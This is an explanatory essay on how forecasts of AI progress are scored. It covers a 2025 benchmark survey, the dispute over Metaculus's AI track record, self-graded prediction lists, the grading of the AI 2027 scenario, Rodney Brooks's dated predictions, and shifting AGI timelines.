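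Expertise alone isn't enough to forecast AI progress well. In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. He later noted that this impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the experts who did well had written down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. People who volunteer to register forecasts may also be better at forecasting than their colleagues.

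*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a standing panel every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's median forecasts for benchmarks were low, but its members disagreed. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI systems to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, by 2030.

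The Institute wants to find out who forecasts such questions best and then see what those people believe about other topics. This may not settle much, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risks to humanity.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asking people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. It attracted 421 respondents, mostly through X and a newsletter. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results with the organisers.

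| Measure | Starting figure shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
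| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the forecasters of 2022 did, though they missed by a wide margin on Cybench. Their forecast of the companies' revenue was barely half the actual figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

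The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because it happened to fall between the forecasts of two groups that were both wrong. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high.

The o3 announcement also affected the rankings. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project's staff, ranked 41st of 413 people on the leaderboard but eighth of the 138 who answered before the announcement. The second ranking is fairer because it compares him only with people who had the same information.

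Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The result fell within the range for about 87% of them on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. Everyone who answered a question was judged against the same outcome, so these figures are weaker evidence than hundreds of independent forecasts would be. If one AI company had grown more slowly, dozens of wrong forecasts would have been right.

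Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted benchmark results about equally well. The survey therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's longer-term view.

### How precise questions came apart

The organisers had written careful resolution criteria, but resolving several questions still required judgement. Four of them concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report higher risk levels in cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that didn't track persuasion, so the organisers had to drop that question.

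In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats either, because the new framework tracked those threats differently. By the end of the year they had resolved it as "Yes". A respondent who gave the median forecast of 30% therefore went from having no score on the question to a Brier score of 0.49. The decision may well have been right, since newer models seem to have met the original description of high risk, but forecasters couldn't have known whether the question would be dropped or resolved.

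The RE-Bench question specified "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the result of 1.13 came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. The highest possible score varies by task, so it matters which two are missing. By the organisers' estimates, the maximum average is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but between 1.54 and 2.03 for five. Some newer models might have scored higher, but nobody had published their scores.

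Epoch AI first reported the best AI system's score on OSWorld as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6 and moved the system from below the human testers' score of 72.4% to just above it. An update to the benchmark in July 2025 also changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so a score from December isn't strictly comparable with one from January.

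People can also disagree about what counts as a score. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's organisers rejected the result because the model had five attempts at each problem. A similar argument arose in 2023, after a system that could run code scored 84.3% on the MATH benchmark. MATH's designers had intended a test without calculators, since a short program can try a thousand answers. But they had stated the restriction in a comment, and a reader saw nothing in the text of the Metaculus question that ruled the result out.

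Out-of-date starting figures misled forecasters. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35%, although the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The revenue question used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, which put the three companies' total at $4.7 billion, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the old number explains roughly 40% of the median forecast's error.

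The revenue question caused other problems too. The organisers wanted December's revenue multiplied by 12, which is far higher than the year's total for a fast-growing company. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, had forecast about $17 billion. In her January 2026 review, she at first blamed her error on misreading the question as asking for the companies' total for the year, which was close to $17 billion. She then concluded that she had probably just multiplied the starting figure. xAI also bought X, the social media company, so the organisers would have to estimate how much of the combined firm's revenue came from AI.

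AI companies run many of the tests themselves and choose which results to publish. Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would not want to advertise their models' hacking ability. They were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, and they overestimated companies' reluctance. The result came from Anthropic, which had rebuilt 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that its model solved 32. A company's figures can also differ from an outsider's. The 24% starting figure for FrontierMath came from OpenAI, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose own tests put o3 at about 19%.

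People who work at AI companies or have early access to models know some results long before the public does. One participant in the 2022 tournament wrote under Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. Another reader thought such people should be welcome to use what they know, and a third replied that doing so would breach their duty to the company. A record built on early access doesn't show how well someone would forecast without it.

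The AI Digest survey also had a judge with a personal interest in the answers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project entered his own forecasts, then resolved the questions and chose the scoring method. He promised to stay anonymous on the leaderboard, which removed his chance of public credit, but his colleagues competed under their own names and one came tenth.

Organisers could prevent many of these problems by specifying the benchmark's version, the number of attempts allowed and an outside tester, and by paying for the final test if no one else runs it. Questions about a company's own risk categories also need a fallback rule for resolving them.

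### The dispute over Metaculus's AI record

In March 2023, Metaculus's public track-record page showed that its crowd forecast did well in general but poorly on AI. A critic observed that the AI score was close to what someone would get by forecasting 50% on every question. Metaculus replied that the figure covered only a small part of its AI questions, and it scored a wider set of 64.

| Forecast | Brier score |
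|---|---|
| Crowd, all topics | 0.126 |
| Crowd, "artificial intelligence" category | 0.237 |
| Crowd, wider set of AI questions | 0.207 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast, wider set | 0.182 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. Metaculus also argued that AI questions are probably harder than most, which would worsen even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's AI forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

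This is a fair reply to anyone who compares 0.237 with 0.126, because the two scores cover different questions. It is a weaker defence against the charge that the crowd performed near chance, because forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing much, as Ada's rain forecasts showed. About 37% of yes-or-no questions in the narrower category resolved "Yes", so someone who said 37% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd.

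The wider set is also inconclusive. The crowd beat the 50% rule by 0.043. If that margin varies by about 0.2 from question to question, confirming it takes (2 × 0.2 / 0.043)² questions, or nearly 90. Metaculus had 64. The crowd probably did know something, but the evidence was weaker than the reply implied.

Metaculus had stronger evidence of accuracy on 88 questions whose answers were numbers or dates. The crowd's average error score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who treated every permitted answer as equally likely. Such a forecaster is easy to beat, because question writers usually allow a range much wider than anyone expects. A prediction of no change would have been a better comparison, given how well it did in the 2022 tournament.

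A separate analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tested whether Metaculus's forecasts in a tournament on AI progress were consistently too high or too low. For each question, the analyst calculated how much probability the forecast had put below the true answer. If the forecasts had no consistent bias, those shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test found no evidence of an uneven spread. This makes a consistent bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were precise.

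Readers in 2023 could also get different scores from the same page. The crowd's 0.126 for all topics was an average over the whole time each question was open. By default the page scored only the crowd's forecast at the time each question resolved, which gave 0.092 for the same period. Metaculus now runs a continuous leaderboard, described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, that compares AI models with its crowd and its professional forecasters on most open questions. The leaderboard mixes all topics, so it can't show whether the crowd has become better at forecasting AI since the dispute.

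### Forecasters who grade themselves

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of AI research, business and politics, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. A year later, the report grades each one as a hit, partial or miss and gives a reason. Its stated policy is never to edit the original wording. By its own count, the *State of AI Report* (2026) has graded 69 predictions, and the success rate depends heavily on how much credit a partial gets.

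| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count for nothing | Partials count half | Partials count in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The year 2025 was the worst on record if partly correct predictions ("partials") get no credit, but as good as 2023 and 2024 if they get full credit. The audit page gives both a strict figure and a half-credit one, with advice to treat partials with suspicion. But in July 2026 the scorecard showed the 2018–2024 record as 66% "with partial credit", while the audit page gave 59%, because the two pages credited partials differently.

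The State of AI Report grades its own predictions more strictly on timing than Kurzweil does. Its 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The 2019 edition marked this as a miss, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Kurzweil would probably have called the prediction "essentially correct".

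The State of AI Report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. It argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events it predicts are unlikely. That is true of its forecast that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, which it marked as correct. But it also marked as correct a prediction that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in Nvidia's market position, which has no threshold and mostly predicts that things will stay the same. If each prediction had a stated probability, readers could see how likely the report had considered each event it got right.

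In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed these predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), on 13 August.

| Task | Probability in January | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
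| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably met |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Match a top player at the game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not met |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not met |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not met |
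| Make an excellent ten-hour adventure game or visual novel | 20% | Not met |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference | 20% | "Beaten in spirit" |

The last verdict is the most debatable. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples that computers had checked. Several people objected that the systems still couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra replied that she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made the forecast. She probably did mean that, but readers can check only what she wrote. Her forecast was 20%, so her Brier score is 0.64 if the verdict is "Yes" and 0.04 if it is "No", a difference of 0.06 in her average over the ten forecasts.

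Cotra counted the result against her own forecast, which makes self-interest an unlikely explanation. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI.

Cotra did much of the grading with two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. On the birthday party forecast, Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, while Sol graded the forecast as still unmet. Fable at first graded the four-minute video forecast as met, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. AI graders can search widely and cheaply, but their first answers needed checking, and Cotra still made the final decisions.

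The Slay the Spire forecast also changed between the two posts, from a win rate "comparable to a top player" in January to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice in August. The change doesn't affect the verdict, because the AI agents she cites lost all 21 games at a slightly raised difficulty. It could have mattered in a closer case, and quoting the January text word for word would have avoided the problem.

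Cotra also made a numerical forecast that may be impossible to score. METR, the AI-testing organisation where she now works, estimates the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best figure in January was just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and about 40 hours.

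Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in a Planned Obsolescence post Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. But METR's test was running out of hard tasks. Only 19 would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of those at least once. The 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the whole range Cotra had forecast. Unless METR can build longer tasks quickly enough, its test will show that her original forecast was too low, but not by how much.

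## Checking predictions about when AI milestones will arrive

Forecasters can build up a record on AI benchmarks because those forecasts can be checked every year or so. A forecast of when AI will match human experts at nearly everything can be checked only once, perhaps decades later, and one event is too few to test anyone's calibration. Two people who agree on every fact about an AI system can also disagree about whether it has matched the experts.

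The most commonly forecast milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI that equals or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* instead defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and criticizes companies for setting a much lower bar when they announce that AGI is close.

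These definitions sound alike but can give opposite answers about the same system. A system that outdoes leading scientists at research but can't follow the plot of a silent film could still meet the "virtually every task" definition, but not the "any task" one. A system that did every office job as well as an average employee would fall short of the best experts, but it might still count as doing "any task", since that definition doesn't specify how well. Two forecasters who both say "AGI by 2032" may therefore be predicting different events.

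### A question whose tests have aged

In January 2020 Metaculus opened a question that avoids such arguments by naming tests. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) predict when one system will pass all four. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick argued in February 2026 that AI had already passed three:

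- OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed the equivalent of a weak Turing test from the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people.
- GPT-3 had passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to.
- GPT-4 had reached the required score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

Only a classic Atari game remained, but three different models had passed the other three tests. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so someone has to decide what counts as its equivalent. In March 2025, Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as ambiguous.

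The crowd's median date for weakly general AI has moved later. An article on the news site The Decoder once gave it as January 2026, which has passed. The table compares later medians with those for a harder Metaculus question on "general AI". That question requires, among other things, a two-hour Turing test with images and audio in which the judges try to expose the machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

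| Date of the crowd forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |

Between October and June, the crowd moved its forecast for the easier milestone eight months later and its forecast for the harder one four months earlier. Slower AI progress can't easily explain both changes. The crowd may now doubt that anyone will soon run the old tests in the required form, or that Metaculus will accept the results. AI models can now play Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old, so the Atari test may be held up more by the lack of a volunteer to run it than by the models' ability.

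The question will also be awkward to score. Metaculus scheduled it to stay open until 2200, so if it resolves in June 2028, it will have been open for about 8 of its 180 years. Metaculus usually scores the time after an early resolution as zero, which would leave even a superb forecaster with only about 5% of their score. The spot score uses forecasts standing on 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so most of the 1,700 forecasters can't earn one.

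### What a passing deadline proves

Even before AGI arrives, each deadline that passes gives readers evidence about the people predicting it. Suppose Tess gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and Umar gives it 2%.

| Result | Tess's probability | Umar's probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the deadline | 20% | 2% | 10 to 1 for Tess |
| No AGI by the deadline | 80% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 for Umar |

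If 2028 arrives without AGI, Umar has barely gained on Tess. He would need to beat her in the same way on eleven or twelve unrelated events to make up for one on which she was right. A missed date is strong evidence only against a forecaster who was nearly certain the event would happen by then, though people often mock forecasters whose dates have passed.

The calculation needs probabilities, which companies rarely give. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt examined this forecast in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he assumed that it meant about 50%. His own estimate was 6%. If powerful AI doesn't appear by early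 2027, the evidence will favour Greenblatt by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1; if it does, the evidence will favour Anthropic by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1.

Greenblatt also tried to make the forecast checkable by proposing three things that powerful AI should be able to automate almost completely: AI research itself, the remote part of most scientific research, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will consider the forecast wrong. People could still argue about a system that manages only one of the three. Outsiders may also have to wait for the answer if a company keeps its best model to itself.

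### Milestones on the way

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2027 should also expect certain things to happen in 2026, and those predictions can be scored sooner. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had offered few of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI would write 90% of code between June and September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't come true, although the details were complicated. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. Amodei's prediction was therefore about a year early if he meant Anthropic's own code, but the filing doesn't show whether he was right if he meant everyone's.

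Greenblatt thought the share of code was a poor measure anyway, since Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of their code. So he drew up a timeline he thought someone with Anthropic's view should accept. In it, AI would make the company's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September.

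The hard part has been measuring this speed-up, which forecasters call "uplift". According to the AI Futures Project, a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4. The testing organisation METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to join the study. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Project, settled on about 2. Anthropic's engineers were ahead of Greenblatt's timeline if the survey is right, but far behind it if METR's figures are.

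The forecast date depends heavily on this number. The Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI to write code. In a simple version of its method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

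| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | about May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | about May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | about September 2027 |

The method produces forecasts that can be checked early. If Kokotajlo is right, uplift should reach 3 around January 2027 and 5 around June. But to check this, someone would have to measure uplift better than anyone has so far.

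### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The most thorough attempt to score a timeline early concerns *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its month-by-month story has AI taking over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence following by the end of that year. The Project calls this last stretch the "takeoff". The story includes many numerical predictions, so the Project could compare them with what happened.

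The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates a pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that reality is on the scenario's schedule and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. Its headline figure of about 65% is an average over categories, such as computing power and revenue. The average over the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%.

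The figures differ because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose all seven ran at 100% of the predicted pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at 55%. The average over predictions would be 76%, but the average over categories would be 64%, because computing power would be only one category out of five.

The forecasters preferred weighting by category because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI progress than its seven entries implied. That is reasonable, but they hadn't announced the weights in advance, and the choice affects any takeoff prediction based on the grade. The table stretches the scenario's calendar, starting from April 2025, to match each pace.

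| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they pushed their own estimate back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They also had to choose which curve to use when grading their forecast of time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Progress was running at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that their model implied. However, the graph they published in April 2025 contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that one. They reported both figures. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast because it uses the curve readers saw in 2025, while the 1.04 is better evidence of whether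 to trust the underlying model.

Uplift got the worst grade, with progress at 17% of the predicted pace. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the forecast was for uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.6, and the graders now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.35. Measured from the old starting point, it gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the new one, it gained 0.25, or 83%. In this example, a single percentage can't show both that progress was nearly as fast as predicted and that AI had been less useful all along than the forecasters believed.

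Reviewers disagreed even about a prediction of a test score. The scenario had coding agents going from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The Project gave the best actual score as 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found a score of 82% at the end of September and called the prediction "remarkably close". The two reviews gave different scores even for the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, probably because the higher one came from a set-up that lets the model make several attempts. They also measured closeness differently. The outside review looked at the distance from the predicted score, and 82% is only three points short of 85%. The Project looked at the share of the predicted gain, and a rise from 72% to 74.5% is less than a fifth of it.

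### The second grading

The Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It found that events were now moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the method, and used 75% as its working figure. AI may have sped up since February, but the Project had also changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old, left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data, and split uplift into two estimates. It could have separated the two effects by also grading February's list with August's data.

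The table collects the choices that the Project made after it knew at least some of the outcomes.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Averaging by category (February) | Lowered the headline from 75% or 84% to 65% |
| Reporting the intended time-horizon curve next to the published one (February) | Offered 1.04 as an alternative to 0.66 |
| Comparing the new uplift estimate with the old starting point (February) | Lowered the grade for uplift |
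| Dropping old predictions (August) | Unclear, since it removed a slow benchmark but also computing predictions that were mostly on schedule |
| Forecasting only what happens if AI goes as fast as is technically feasible (August) | Left the pace alone but made the dates harder to mark wrong |

The Project explained each of these choices, and the ones that most affected February's headline made it look worse, so it probably wasn't trying to flatter itself. The last choice still makes the forecasts harder to check. The Project had never been clear about whether it was predicting what would happen or what could happen without government intervention, and its forecasters had been assuming different things. They have now settled on the second, so a law that slowed AI research would void the forecast rather than prove it wrong, and people could argue for years about whether some smaller delay had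 political or technical causes.

The August review also acknowledged misses. The scenario predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would be secure against organised criminal hackers, and the authors didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level. The scenario's largest numerical error was its prediction of a survey result on how much the public worries about AI. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. They may have, but a forecaster could offer a similar explanation after any miss.

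### Outside graders

Independent graders remove the conflict of interest but still have to make most of the same choices. One tracker, whose maintainer has no connection with the Project, follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. In 2026 it had the following results:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
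| Not yet testable | 9 |

The maintainer counted 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only confirmed predictions would give 26%, and leaving out the two undecided groups would give 27 out of 31, or 87%. The tracker isn't fully independent, since its maintainer checks some verdicts against the Project's own grading. It did show that most capabilities were arriving late but some dangers were early, a pattern that isn't visible in the Project's averages. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the equivalent model does so in the story.

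Graders have also disagreed about *Situational Awareness*, a long June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted enormous spending on data centres and an arms race with China. In March 2026 one reader had the AI model Claude check the main claims and Google's Gemini criticise the results. The resulting scorecard listed revenue as the clearest miss, because the essay predicted that AI would earn $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate at the time was $60 billion. Another reader objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months to go, wasn't so bad.

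A different scorecard, from June 2026, picked another prediction as the clearest miss. Of the eight predictions it graded, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best private ones. Readers also disputed this verdict, arguing that the best models were still private and that investors clearly thought the lead was worth paying for.

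The June grader handled the ambiguity well with an explicit rule to grade what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, not the most defensible meaning someone could find later. They also published what would change each verdict. The "wrong" verdict would return to "open" if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two model generations in a row. These conditions limit the grader's freedom later, but they came two years after the essay. If Aschenbrenner had written them in 2024, the argument about what "fade" means would have been much shorter.

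"On track" is also a weak verdict, because a forecast with a 2027 deadline can be rated on track in every review before then and still turn out wrong.

### Rodney Brooks's one-sided dates

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth review. He has never changed the original predictions, dates or comments, and writes his updates in a separate column. He concludes that he did pretty well and was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

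Most of his predictions use the label NET, for "no earlier than", or NIML, for "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. Of the 18 about cars, only one also has a latest date. The other 17 can fail only if something happens too soon. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he counts the prediction as right, while admitting that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". By the same rule, a prediction of "no earlier than 2090" would also have counted as right.

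Predictions with two dates are more informative than predictions with one. Brooks predicted that private companies would begin flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and no later than 2026. He was right about the first date but wrong about the second.

He lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen have come due, and he counts all of them as failures. His own one-sided dates look very good by comparison, but we can't tell from them whether he was sceptical by the right amount.

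The hardest case is Waymo, Google's robot taxi company. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one. He added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but aren't what people had expected, instead of marking the prediction as too pessimistic. He did this because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

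Brooks has good evidence that driverless taxis' remote operators matter. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars asked for human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections across San Francisco. But he created the category for services with remote operators after the event, and his 2018 entry didn't mention remote help. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) loosened the rule for another prediction, that 50 big cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028, by letting services with remote operators count. This makes the prediction easier to refute, but he still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 in a single year. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 prediction, he would probably have to mark it wrong.

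Brooks also made a vaguer prediction, that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling it, but in his own January review he describes them as built on deep neural networks, so a strict grader could reasonably refuse to count them.

Readers can make these objections only because Brooks kept his 2018 wording public. The five predictions he added in 2025 will be harder to check. One is that the dexterity of robots in everyday use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and he has already noted that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic.

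### A reputation from one essay

The AI 2027 scenario got much of its attention from the earlier success of its lead author, Kokotajlo. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, then lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't arrive. The scenario itself cites "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

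Kokotajlo's essay meets several conditions that most famous predictions fail. It was public, dated and detailed, and it came out when most forecasters expected far less progress. That year, Eli Lifland, later Kokotajlo's co-author, put the median date for AGI at about 2060.

The 2021 essay is one success, and how much it proves depends on how many people tried. Few people wrote anything so specific that year, which makes luck a weaker explanation, but nobody kept a list of the forecasts that failed. The essay's correct details also aren't independent, since most of them follow from one correct judgment that language models would keep improving as companies made them bigger. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and graded the essay, is a co-author of AI 2027, so he isn't an outside judge.

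There is some separate evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, such as his high rank in the AI Digest survey. Neither result tests the central claim of AI 2027, that AI will soon do AI research and progress will then speed up enormously. Kokotajlo has said that he originally meant to continue the 2021 essay up to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, so his record ends before the predicted speed-up.

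### Revising a date honestly

Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI has changed many times. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his and Lifland's medians since 2018. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the Project announced in spring 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
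| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When the forecast dates were pushed back in 2025, several newspapers reported that the expert behind AI 2027 had delayed his prediction. Some of them wrongly compared the original mode, the single most likely year, with the new medians, the dates by which the chance reaches 50%. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest later, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median had moved to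 2028 by publication, and it moved back about two and a half more years over the next nine months.

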